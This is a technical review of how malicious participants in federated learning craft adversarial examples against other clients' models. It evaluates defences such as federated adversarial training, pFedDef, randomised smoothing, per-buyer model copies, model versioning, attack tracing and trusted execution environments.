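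The corrected theorem gives an attacker some assurance about similar victims: if a victim's label distribution is almost the same as the attacker's, their losses cannot be far apart. A victim with very different data may still misclassify the attacker's input, because a large upper bound on the gap between losses permits a large gap but does not require one.

The guarantee for similar victims also has a gap. If two clients have the same label distribution, the bound is zero, which implies that their models are identical. But two hospitals that each have 20% tumour scans and 80% healthy ones would train different local models if they used different scanners. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each class produces the same average gradient at every client, so clients can differ only in their class proportions.

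Xiong and colleagues found that the gap in loss grew with the difference in label distributions, with Spearman correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. A moderate correlation is about what one would expect from an upper bound, because the gap must be small for similar clients but can be small or large for dissimilar ones. It also means that most of the variation has other causes, such as differences between images of the same class. The reported p-values are close to zero, but they may overstate the evidence if the calculation treated pairs of clients as independent, because each client belongs to many pairs.

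## Does training on adversarial examples protect the clients?

Adversarial training makes attacks by other clients less successful but does not stop them. Some defence is necessary, because *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) reports that ordinary federated models, like centrally trained ones, have zero accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Adversarial training can protect a federated model fairly well against outsiders, but a malicious client also receives the adversarially trained model and can search it for remaining weaknesses.

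### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each example:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget ε that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. E is the average over the training examples.

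The inner problem has an exact answer for the spam filter. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the sender can lower the score by at most 0.2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With the original weights 3, −2 and 1, that is enough to get the message (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) through. With the weights 3, −0.5 and 0.5, the same message scores 1.4, and the sender can lower the score by at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the filter blocks the message despite any change within the budget. But the filter now makes little use of the second and third numbers, which may have helped it recognise legitimate email.

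Neural networks have no such formula, so trainers approximate the inner maximum with an attack, usually PGD. Zizzo and colleagues brought the method to federated learning in 2020, according to Kim and colleagues, and called it federated adversarial training (FAT). A round runs as in FedAvg, except for how each client trains on its own data:

1. It takes a batch and runs PGD on its local model to alter some or all of the examples, keeping their correct labels.
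2. It trains on the altered examples, usually together with unaltered ones, and goes on to the next batch.

The adversarial examples never leave the client, and the server's role doesn't change. Kim and colleagues save work by letting clients store the examples and update them only every several rounds.

### Hardened against outsiders, less so against participants

The table compares the robust accuracy of FedAvg with and without adversarial training in Kim and colleagues' experiments:

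| Dataset | Outsider, FedAvg | Outsider, FAT | Participant, FedAvg | Participant, FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 77% | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 31% | 1% | 7% |
| Fake News | 25% | 61% | 0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the hardened model resisted about three-quarters of the outsider's examples but less than a third of the participant's. In another set of experiments, with an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 instead of 4.5, the figures were 69% and 26%.

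An outsider computes perturbations from a different model's gradient, and many of them rely on weaknesses that adversarial training has removed from the victim's model. A participant runs PGD on the adversarially trained model itself, so it finds the perturbations that still work.

The comparison probably understates how well outsiders can attack. Kim and colleagues do not mention any adversarial training of the outsider's surrogate. An outsider who trained the surrogate this way might do better, since some experiments have found that attacks transfer more easily between adversarially trained classifiers than between ordinary ones.

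The 0% on Fake News means that adversarial training gave no protection against participants. One possible reason is that an attack budget suited to pixels is far too large for the list of numbers that represents an article, in which case no classifier could resist the attack. The unhardening experiments described earlier began with a robust accuracy of 38.0% on Fake News, so the failure may be specific to these settings.

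### A filter on the singular values of the input

Xiong and colleagues report much higher figures for FAT, which they combined with FedProx. They also propose an addition, a filter that alters each image before the network processes it. The ranges in the table cover two network designs and four attacks:

| Dataset and split | Robust accuracy, FAT | Robust accuracy, FAT with filter | Gain in percentage points |
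|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 78.0–84.2% | 79.9–85.4% | 1.2–4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 45.1–49.0% | 49.9–56.8% | 4.6–9.3 |
| SVHN, IID | 42.9–60.4% | 45.6–64.0% | 1.6–7.4 |
| SVHN, non-IID | 23.2–32.9% | 25.0–36.3% | 1.1–3.4 |

The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of pixels as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called its singular value:

x = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V contain the patterns, and Σ contains the singular values. The filter multiplies the singular values by a mask M and puts the image back together:

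filtered x = U (Σ ⊙ M) Vᵀ

A four-pixel picture with the values (3, 1 / 1, 3) is the sum of a uniform pattern (2, 2 / 2, 2), whose singular value is 4, and a chequered pattern (1, −1 / −1, 1), whose singular value is 2. If the mask keeps the first pattern and halves the second, the picture becomes (2.5, 1.5 / 1.5, 2.5). An attacker who strengthens the chequered pattern, changing each original pixel by 0.4, then changes each filtered pixel by only 0.2.

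Each client learns the mask together with the network's weights, by minimising

α · (loss on ordinary images) + (1 − α) · (loss on adversarial images) + (μ/2) ‖w − wᵗ‖²

with α = 0.5. The last term is FedProx's usual pull towards the global weights. The hope is that the mask will learn to suppress patterns that attacks exploit and keep those that identify the object.

The filter improved robust accuracy in every test, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The largest loss was 2.6 percentage points, for one network on non-IID CIFAR-10, while the other network gained 3.0 points on the same data. But an attacker who takes part in training would also have a filter and could compute gradients through it. Xiong and colleagues do not say whether their attacker did so. The server in their algorithm averages only the weights, so the victim's mask may differ from the attacker's, but the attacker's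 mask would still be a reasonable guess at the victim's.

### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that FAT protects FedProx clients better than FedAvg clients. The experiments differ in too many ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps | four related multi-step attacks, 100 steps |
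| Budget | 4.5 in the ℓ2 norm | 8/255, presumably in the ℓ∞ norm |
| Attacker's model | the victim's own hardened model, or an outsider's FedAvg model | a "local surrogate", perhaps hardened, perhaps not |
| Scale of the inputs | not stated | not stated |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues' budget is about 2.6 times the largest ℓ2 change that 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10 (√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74). However, programmers often standardise images before training by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If Kim and colleagues did this, their budget is only 0.9 to 1.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, below the 1.74 that 8/255 allows.

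The step size is uncertain for the same reason. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, which is about 25/255 on the ordinary scale but only 5/255 or 6/255 if the images were standardised. The paper's accompanying code, *pFedDef v1*, takes its data handling from the FedEM project, and the code's instructions do not mention scaling. Kim and colleagues' attack may therefore have been stronger or weaker than Xiong and colleagues'.

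The attacker's model probably matters even more. With IID data, the local models of FedProx clients should be very similar, so an attack made on a hardened local model would be close to a white-box attack. Yet one of Xiong and colleagues' networks kept 84.2% accuracy against 100 steps of a PGD-like attack, whereas the network that Mądry and colleagues hardened centrally kept only 45.8% against 20 steps with the same budget. One of the attacks also hardly affected a centralised model in Xiong and colleagues' study, lowering its accuracy only from 95.7% to 94.6%.

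The most likely explanation is that Xiong and colleagues' attacker used a surrogate without adversarial training. This would put it in much the same position as Kim and colleagues' outsider, and 78–84% would be consistent with the outsider's 77%. If so, Xiong and colleagues' figures do not show how well the defence works against a current participant, who would have a copy of the adversarially trained model. They might still apply to a client that left before the others began adversarial training.

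Their training method may also favour such transferred attacks. Each client creates its adversarial examples at the start of a round, then trains on them for up to three passes through the data. By the end, the examples are no longer the worst ones for the updated model, so the client only approximates the min–max objective.

The two papers also report conflicting results for non-IID data. Xiong and colleagues found that FAT was much less effective on such data, but Kim and colleagues found that robust accuracy against participants' attacks was higher when the clients' data were less alike. Kim and colleagues show this only in a graph, for two degrees of similarity, and do not explain why it happened with FAT.

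### What adversarial training costs

Kim and colleagues' FAT model classified 74% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly in the experiments with the smaller budget, compared with 81% for FedAvg. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points, which is small for a defence of this kind and another sign that their adversarial examples may have been easy. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured how the trade-off depends on the attack used in training in *Lorica*, a method for hardening large vision models on small devices. When they increased the number of PGD steps from 3 to 15, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.4%.

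Stronger attacks also take more computing time. Each PGD step needs about as much work as an ordinary training step, because both run the model forwards and compute a gradient backwards. A client that alters half of its examples with ten steps does about 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 times the usual work. If it regenerates the altered examples only every tenth pass through the data, the average falls to 1.5 times, but the stored examples become outdated. With their personalised version of FAT, Kim and colleagues found little benefit from altering more than 30% of the data or using more than five steps.

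Even this may be too much for weak devices. Qi and colleagues timed conventional FAT on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles. For their largest model, one pass through the data took about 40 minutes and needed 11.4 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their method trains only small added modules, which reduced this to 23 minutes and 5.4 gigabytes.

Training on examples from the one-step attack takes less computation. *SAFE* (2026) does this for federated brain–computer interfaces because the clients have little computing power. However, it can weaken the protection considerably. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with training on PGD examples, using centralised CIFAR-10 data. Against the one-step attack, the model trained on PGD examples had a robust accuracy of 47.1%, while the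 model trained on one-step examples had only 27.3%, even though it was trained on the same attack used in the test.

A federation can also leave adversarial training to the clients that have the resources for it. *RobQFL* (El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 simulated clients that trained small quantum models on 8 × 8 pixel images. When 20% to 50% of the clients used adversarial training, accuracy under moderate attacks rose by about 15 percentage points, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 2. The models distinguished only three classes, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

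### Clients that harden the model in different directions

Non-IID data can harm any federated model, and adversarial training can worsen the problem. A client with only cat and dog images can train its model to resist changes that make a cat look like a dog, but it has no truck images with which to train the boundary between cats and trucks. Another client's update may move that boundary and make the first client's cat images easier to misclassify as trucks. Because adversarial examples lie close to the boundaries, these conflicts affect them before they affect ordinary images.

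El Maouaki and colleagues found that robustness fell by half when they sorted the data so that most clients had nearly a single class. *CalFAT*, from 2022, reports that earlier forms of FAT become unstable and lose ordinary accuracy when clients have different proportions of each class. It adjusts the scores that each client's model gives to the classes to compensate for the unequal proportions.

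Dang and colleagues instead give every client some of the same data. With ten clients that each held a single CIFAR-10 class, FAT produced a model with 11.0% ordinary accuracy, about as good as guessing. After each client received 500 shared images of every class, ordinary accuracy rose to 67.4%, and robust accuracy against one of the stronger attacks rose from 11% to 54%. This works if a suitable public dataset exists. To do the same, hospitals or banks that joined a federation because they could not share records would have to find 5,000 shareable ones.

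Adversarial training may also expose more of the clients' private data. It fits the model to the whole region around each training example, which may make training examples easier to distinguish from unseen ones. A client with a copy of the weights could then test whether a particular record was used in training. Xiong and colleagues did not study privacy attacks, so their results don't show how much privacy the clients would lose in exchange for protection against adversarial examples.

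### Do newer methods consider attacks by participants?

The 2025 and 2026 work on FAT discussed here focuses on non-IID data and weak devices. Dang and colleagues describe FAT as a defence against outsiders. Qi and colleagues consider attackers who break into a client's device or know the public model the clients started from, but their malicious clients only poison training. Neither paper considers one client attacking another.

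Their experiments are still relevant because they include white-box attacks. If all clients share one model, any participant can carry out a white-box attack on it, however the attacker is labelled. If clients have personalised models, as in *Lorica*, a white-box attack on the victim's model is at least as dangerous as an attack crafted on another client's model, provided the white-box attack is strong enough to find the victim's weaknesses.

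Some published results suggest that the attacks were not strong enough. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a model's accuracy under the worst possible attack cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy on the same images. Dang and colleagues' model for ten clients with IID data classified 66.2% of ordinary images correctly but 77% of those altered by PGD. One of the FAT methods that Qi and colleagues used for comparison had an accuracy of 39.3% on ordinary images and 42.5% under PGD.

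In Dang and colleagues' case, part of the reason may be that they add random noise to the test images, which can disrupt a computed perturbation. A participant who knew about the noise could compensate by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of each image. These robust accuracies therefore probably overestimate how well clients would resist each other's attacks.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

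Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since a better attack may always defeat it. Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. In their review of earlier defences, Kim and colleagues note that Chen, Kailkhura and others proposed combining randomised smoothing with federated adversarial training in 2021.

The client does not classify the input x directly. It makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs its model f on all of them and takes the most common answer:

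g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ for each input number. Suppose that f returns the winning class with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

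The guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than R, however the attacker found it, so it holds even against a participant who knows the model's weights and σ. Adversarial training, by contrast, loses much of its effect when the attacker obtains the hardened model.

The guarantee's weakness is its small radius. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58 in the example. Covering that change with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white. Few pictures would remain recognisable under so much noise. The guarantee also ensures only that the answer will not change, so if the model misclassifies the original image, it will misclassify the altered one as well.

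Smoothing is slow too, because the client has to run the model many times to estimate p. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, the client can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62 for σ = 0.25. A hospital might accept 1,000 runs for one scan, but that would probably take too long for a car that has to read road signs as it passes them.

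The word "certified" does not always refer to this kind of guarantee. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, by Zizzo and Rawat, deals with poisoning in a federation that uses adversarial training. Robust aggregation usually relies on having enough honest clients in each round, which is hard to ensure when phones join whenever they are idle and charging. Zizzo and Rawat consider rounds in which all the selected clients may be malicious.

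## Does giving clients different models protect them?

Clients with different models are harder to attack than clients that share one, and adversarial training adds to this protection. But clients in a federation learn from each other, so their models are still similar in many ways. The main evidence on how much the differences help comes from Kim and colleagues' experiments, in which the attackers did not use everything a participant knows.

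### How FedEM mixes shared models

The personalised method in those experiments, FedEM, comes from *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (2021). It assumes that every client's data is a blend of a few underlying distributions. In a photo app, one distribution might consist mainly of pets and another mainly of vehicles, though nobody has to define them in advance. The clients jointly train one component model per distribution, and each client calculates its own mixture of the components. One round has five steps:

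1. The server sends all the component models to every client.
2. The client estimates the probability q that each of its examples came from each distribution. For example i and component m, this is proportional to π_c,m · exp(−L(θ_m, x_i, y_i)), where π_c,m is the component's current weight in client c's mixture and L is the component's loss on the example.
3. The client averages these probabilities over its examples to get its new mixture weights.
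4. It trains every component on its own data, counting each example in proportion to q.
5. It returns the trained components, and the server averages each one separately, as in FedAvg.

Suppose three components have equal weights and their losses on a picture are 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the picture mostly influences the first component. The mixture weights stay on the client. A client that joins after training can take the finished components and fit only the weights to its own data.

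FedEM requires more computation and communication than FedAvg because each client trains and sends several models (three in Kim and colleagues' experiments). It also relies on a strong assumption, as *Personalized Federated Learning under Mixture of Distributions* points out, that all clients have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in how inputs relate to labels. Hospitals with different scanners would violate this assumption. Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clients also violate it, because each holds different proportions of the classes and therefore a different mix of pictures. FedEM still worked for these clients, but it was less accurate than FedAvg.

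### How pFedDef adds adversarial training

Kim and colleagues found that FedEM alone left clients with a robust accuracy of only 13% on CIFAR-10, so they combined it with adversarial training and called the result pFedDef. It works as follows:

1. The operator sets a target G, the share of all training data that should be adversarial. Each client c reports R_c, the largest share of its own data that it can afford to alter.
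2. An allocation procedure gives each client a share F_c, which is at most R_c.
3. Every Q rounds, the client runs PGD on its current model to alter that share of its data, keeping the correct labels.
4. In each round, the clients run FedEM on the altered and unaltered examples together.

Very frequent updates (a very small Q) reduced robustness because the adversarial examples changed faster than the networks could learn from them. Robustness also fell when Q was large.

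The allocation procedure lets strong clients do extra work for weak ones with similar data. At first, each client gets the target share or as much as it can afford. The procedure then picks clients with spare capacity in random order and raises their shares in small steps, trying to minimise

Σ_m | Σ_c F_c n_c π_c,m − G Σ_c n_c π_c,m |

where n_c is the number of examples client c holds. For each component, the first sum is the amount of adversarial data it receives and the second is its target. (The published formula omits the second sum over clients, but the explanation implies it.)

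Suppose three clients hold 1,000 examples each, there are two components and G is 0.5. Clients A and B have mixture weights 0.8 and 0.2, while C has 0.2 and 0.8. A is an old phone that cannot generate adversarial examples, and B and C can each alter 70% of their data. The components should receive 900 and 600 adversarial examples, but with B and C at 50%, each component receives only 500, a total shortfall of 500. Raising B to 70% reduces the shortfall to 300. Raising C to 57.5% reduces it to 225, and the procedure stops there because any more from C would give the second component too many. B generates most of the extra adversarial examples because its data resembles A's.

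Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with some clients that could alter up to 70% of their data and others that could alter none. The procedure increased robustness, especially when few clients could alter their data, and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. However, whoever runs it needs to know every client's mixture weights, which FedEM otherwise keeps private. An attacker who obtained them could reconstruct each victim's exact model.

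### What pFedDef achieved

The table compares pFedDef with federated adversarial training (FAT), in which all clients share one model, and with clients that each did adversarial training alone:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Robust accuracy against a participant | Robust accuracy against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FAT | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
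| CIFAR-10 | Alone | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| CelebA | FAT | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| CelebA | Alone | 58% | 35% | 37% |
| Fake News | FAT | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Fake News | Alone | 79% | 48% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | FAT | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | Alone | 26% | 7% | 9% |

pFedDef was more robust than FAT against attacks by participating clients on all four datasets. The paper reports a relative gain of at least 60%. That figure comes from CIFAR-10, where pFedDef resisted 48% of the attacker's examples and FAT resisted 30%. The gain is 18 percentage points, and 52% of the examples still succeed against pFedDef. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently, three attempts would fool a pFedDef client at least once 89% of the time, compared with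 97% for a FAT client.

On CIFAR-10, this protection lowers ordinary accuracy by 14 points compared with FAT and 27 compared with undefended FedAvg. pFedDef classifies 66% of ordinary inputs and 48% of attacked inputs correctly, while FAT manages 80% and 30%, so pFedDef has better overall accuracy only when more than 44% of a client's inputs come from an attacking participant. Few spam filters or road-sign readers would face that many attacks, so pFedDef makes sense on CIFAR-10 only if an error caused by an attacker is much more harmful than an ordinary one. The case for pFedDef is stronger on CelebA, where robust accuracy almost doubled with no loss of ordinary accuracy. CelebA is also the more realistic test because Kim and colleagues did not divide its data among the clients artificially. On Fake News, pFedDef did only slightly better than clients that trained alone and so shared nothing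 with an attacker.

The figures may understate how well pFedDef resists the attack itself, because the altered images came from the attacker's data, not the victim's. If clients classified each other's unaltered images as accurately as their own, the attack would have lowered accuracy from 66% to 48% for pFedDef but from 80% to 30% for FAT. Many of the errors under pFedDef would then have occurred even without the attack.

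### Does adversarial training push the models apart?

Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater differences between the clients' models. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between two clients' decision boundaries in the direction of an attack (the adversarial inter-boundary distance) was 4.48 for FedEM and 32.7 for pFedDef, almost as high as the 33.3 for clients that did adversarial training alone.

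The other measures changed much less. The distance in the direction of real images from other classes rose from 6.82 to 8.81, and gradient misalignment rose from 0.78 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in both cases. Adversarial training may therefore have moved every client's boundary further from the images without making the models much less alike. For example, if two boundaries move from 2 and 3 units away from an image to 20 and 30, the difference between them grows from 1 to 10, although their ratio stays the same. The larger distance is still good for the clients, but it could come from hardening each model rather than from added diversity.

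The effect of similar data also fits poorly with the idea that diversity protects clients. Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among clients in two ways, one of which gave them more similar data. With more similar data, FedEM became less robust, as one would expect, but pFedDef became more robust, which they do not explain. Perhaps clients with a broader range of classes generated adversarial examples that were useful to more of the other clients. Both personalised methods lost ordinary accuracy in this test because clients with similar data benefit less from having their own models.

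### Local tuning as a simpler alternative

Clients can also personalise an ordinary federated model by local tuning, which means training it for a few more rounds on their own data. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, this made both FedAvg and FAT models steadily more robust to attacks by other clients, and tuned FAT models reached about the same robustness as pFedDef. With too much tuning, the models overfitted and their accuracy on ordinary inputs fell. Tuning made FedEM somewhat more robust and hardly affected pFedDef.

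This weakens the case for pFedDef, since tuning needs only one shared model and no mixture weights. But the attackers in these experiments used their own tuned models, which tuning had moved in a different direction from the victim's. A real attacker could keep the shared model from before tuning, which may be closer to every victim's model than the attacker's tuned one is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples made with outdated copies still fooled the finished model at least 90% of the time, which suggests that a few rounds of further training may offer little protection against this attack.

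### Attackers who know about the mixture

When clients have different models, colluding attackers might be able to combine what they know. Kim and colleagues tested this with three attackers whose data came from different underlying distributions and together covered all three. Averaging the attackers' perturbations made the attack more successful against FedEM but not against pFedDef. The researchers conclude that pFedDef defends the whole range of possible mixtures.

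The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Averaging perturbations can shrink them, because changes in different directions partly cancel out. For example, three perpendicular perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.5 have an average of length 4.5/√3 ≈ 2.6. Kim and colleagues do not mention scaling the average back to the full budget. If they did not, the colluders' extra information came with a smaller perturbation, and the shrinkage would have been greatest against models whose weaknesses differ most.

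A participant may not need colluders, because it lacks only the victim's mixture weights. It could estimate these the way a newcomer does, by fitting them to data that resembles the victim's.

An attacker could also fool a victim without knowing its weights, because if all the components give the same wrong label a higher probability than the correct one, every possible mixture of them does too. Suppose the three components assign an altered stop sign probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.45 for "stop", and 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55 for "speed limit". A victim with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gets 0.40 for "stop" and 0.60 for "speed limit", and no other weights would reverse the order. An attacker could search for such images by running PGD on all three components at once. Adversarial training may make these images rare within the perturbation budget, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this attack or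 one that estimates the weights. The 48% is therefore pFedDef's robust accuracy against attackers who use only their own mixture, and a better attack would probably lower it.

### Deliberately different copies

A provider can also start with one finished model and make a different copy for each user. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, consider a company that sells a classifier to many buyers, one of whom attacks another. The attacker is in much the same position as a malicious client, except that the buyers take no part in training.

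The company could train each copy separately from different random seeds, but on their hardware this took more than an hour per copy. They propose "parameter rewriting", which needs no further training. In the version that worked best, the company adds a small extra function R_i to the original model M, then rescales the total:

M_i(x) = (M(x) + R_i(x)) / ‖M(x) + R_i(x)‖₁

The extra function compares the image with patterns generated from a secret seed that differs for each buyer. Its output can change steeply when the image changes slightly, so the function adds bumps and holes, called attractors, to the model's smooth surface. An attack on one copy tends to follow these slopes into a nearby hole. Another buyer's copy has holes in other places, so the same input usually fails there.

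They tested three attacks that observe only the predicted label. The table shows how often an example that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled another:

| Dataset | Attack | Separately trained copies | Rewritten copies | Separately trained and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 5.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 5.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | GeoDA | 27.0% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
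| GTSRB (road signs) | Boundary | 5.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | GeoDA | 7.8% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

The best-known result is the 0.5% transfer rate for HopSkipJump on road signs, compared with 7.0% between separately trained copies (6.5% in the paper's abstract). Rewriting lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points, and each copy needed only 2 kilobytes of extra storage. But the 0.5% is a favourable case, because on the same dataset GeoDA's examples transferred slightly more often between rewritten copies than between separately trained ones.

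All the rates are probably low partly because these attacks look for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy. Their examples lie just beyond that copy's decision boundary, so a slight difference in another copy is enough to defeat them. An attacker who wanted to fool other copies would push the input further. In Li and colleagues' tests, PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 transferred between centralised CIFAR-10 models 91% of the time. The networks and budgets were different, but the contrast with 5.8% suggests that a stronger attack would do better here too.

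Colluding buyers can also average the outputs of their copies to weaken the attractors. In an initial test, the attack's success rose gradually with the number of copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, improved the defence by varying the attractors' strength between inputs. The attractors are strong where the model's two leading classes have similar scores or scores that are far apart, and weak in between. With the original method, collusion's success rate rose in proportion to the number of copies, but with the new one it levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. They also adapted the Boundary attack for colluders, but could run it with only ten copies on CIFAR-10, too few to tell whether its success would level off.

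### Why these copies do not suit federated learning

Both forms of rewriting assume that buyers can query their copies but cannot inspect their internals. The collusion test allowed for attackers who had reconstructed the parameters, but they still searched the copies with the attractors in place. A client with full access could delete the extra function, leaving the original model, which is identical in every copy. An input that fools this model by a wide enough margin will also fool the rewritten copies, since the extra function changes their scores only by a limited amount.

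Training also makes it hard to protect clients by giving them different models. McMahan and colleagues found that a server cannot usefully average networks that started from different random weights. If the server instead averaged updates to a shared model and added the attractors only when it released the finished copies, the clients would have held the model without attractors throughout training, and even an old version would be a good surrogate. To prevent this, the server would have to hide the shared model from the clients in every round.

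FedEM avoids the averaging problem by having all clients train the same components, but sharing components also lets a participant know a lot about the others' models.

### Replacing a model that has leaked

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who can read the weights of every earlier version of a model. After discovering a leak, the owner replaces the model with a new version that should resist adversarial examples made using the old ones.

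The owner creates each version by adding "hidden data" to the training set. For each class it wants to protect, it picks a point far from the real images in the network's feature space (the network's internal numerical representation of images). It generates artificial images whose features lie close to that point, labels them as members of the class, and trains a new network from scratch on the real and artificial images. This changes the decision boundary differently for each version. Ding and colleagues trained 50 candidates and built a sequence of eight, each time adding the candidate that best resisted attacks made on all the versions already in the sequence.

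They analyse a simplified case with two classes and straight decision boundaries. If A₁ and A₂ are the regions where an attacker can fool each version, the transfer from the first to the second is

area(A₁ ∩ A₂) / area(A₁)

With two versions of the model, the owner can tilt the decision boundaries in opposite directions so that the regions containing adversarial examples do not overlap and no adversarial examples transfer. With more versions, some overlap is unavoidable. In one example, the upper limit on transfer from all earlier versions rises to 0.17 with four versions and 0.4 with eight.

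Real networks showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples made on one version of the model fooled another 19% of the time on average, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 92.1% to 91.4%. But an attacker with all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter that recognises examples made on earlier versions reduced this to 22.5%. So if each client had its own version, a lone attacker would be fairly weak, but seven colluding clients would be strong. Ding and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, so one who accepts any wrong label might succeed more often.

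To give each client its own version, a federation would have to repeat the whole training for every candidate version, and everyone who helped to train a version would receive it. The method fits better when a client has left or been expelled. The remaining clients could retrain from scratch with new hidden data, which should make the former client's copy less useful for attacks than if they had continued the same training run. Ding and colleagues tested only centralised training, so it is unknown whether hidden data works as well when many clients train on different data.

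### Tracing an example to the copy it came from

Giving clients different copies may also help identify an attacker afterwards. *Sitatapatra* (2019), an early method, gives each model a different key to block transfer. As a side effect, a classifier trained on 5,000 adversarial examples could often identify which model an attacker had used. The paper also reports that it was difficult to train models with many different keys.

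Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies for this purpose. Each copy adds the output of a small network T_i, called a tracer, to that of the main classifier C:

M_i(x) = C(x) + α T_i(x)

The tracer is easier to fool than the classifier, so an attack on copy i mostly exploits its tracer, T_i. An investigator who finds an adversarial example runs it through every tracer and calculates how much higher each one scores the wrong label than the correct one. The tracer with the largest difference identifies the source. If the differences for three copies were 1.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the investigator would suspect the owner of the first.

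With five copies of a CIFAR-10 model and the largest α used for tracing, the method identified the copy an adversarial example came from in 95.9% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the attack. But many of those cases were harmless because the example fooled only that copy. With HopSkipJump, only 108 of 1,000 examples fooled another copy, and the method traced 75% of these correctly. With another attack, QEBA, 342 examples fooled another copy, and the method traced 94% of them correctly.

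When two owners colluded, the accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Fang and colleagues restored it to 97.5% by giving each copy a slightly different main classifier, but the copies must then be trained separately again, and averaging them is again a problem. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) instead marks each copy with a random mask and proposes ways to trace an example both with and without the original image.

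Fang and colleagues also assume that attackers can only query their copies. A client that can read the weights could attack C alone, and its adversarial examples would then carry no trace of its tracer. With ten classes, the basic method also yields only 90 sufficiently different tracers, although the researchers suggest a way to make more. Ninety is enough for a consortium of hospitals or banks but not for millions of phones. Even among five hospitals, a tracing accuracy of 98% would mean accusing the wrong one in about one case in fifty.

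## Can secure hardware keep clients from attacking their own copy?

Secure hardware can hide part of a model from the client that runs it, making the gradients needed for attacks such as PGD harder to compute. It does not stop attacks that work without those gradients, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Pelta, a defence by Queyrut and colleagues, illustrates both the appeal and the weaknesses of this approach.

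### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected part of a processor. Software outside it, including the operating system, should not be able to read or change what is inside, so a device's owner can run a program in the enclave without seeing its data. Intel SGX protects part of a program's memory, AMD SEV and Intel TDX protect whole virtual machines, and Arm TrustZone divides the processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world". An enclave can also prove to a remote server what program it is running, a process called attestation. A federated server could require this proof before sending secret weights to a client.

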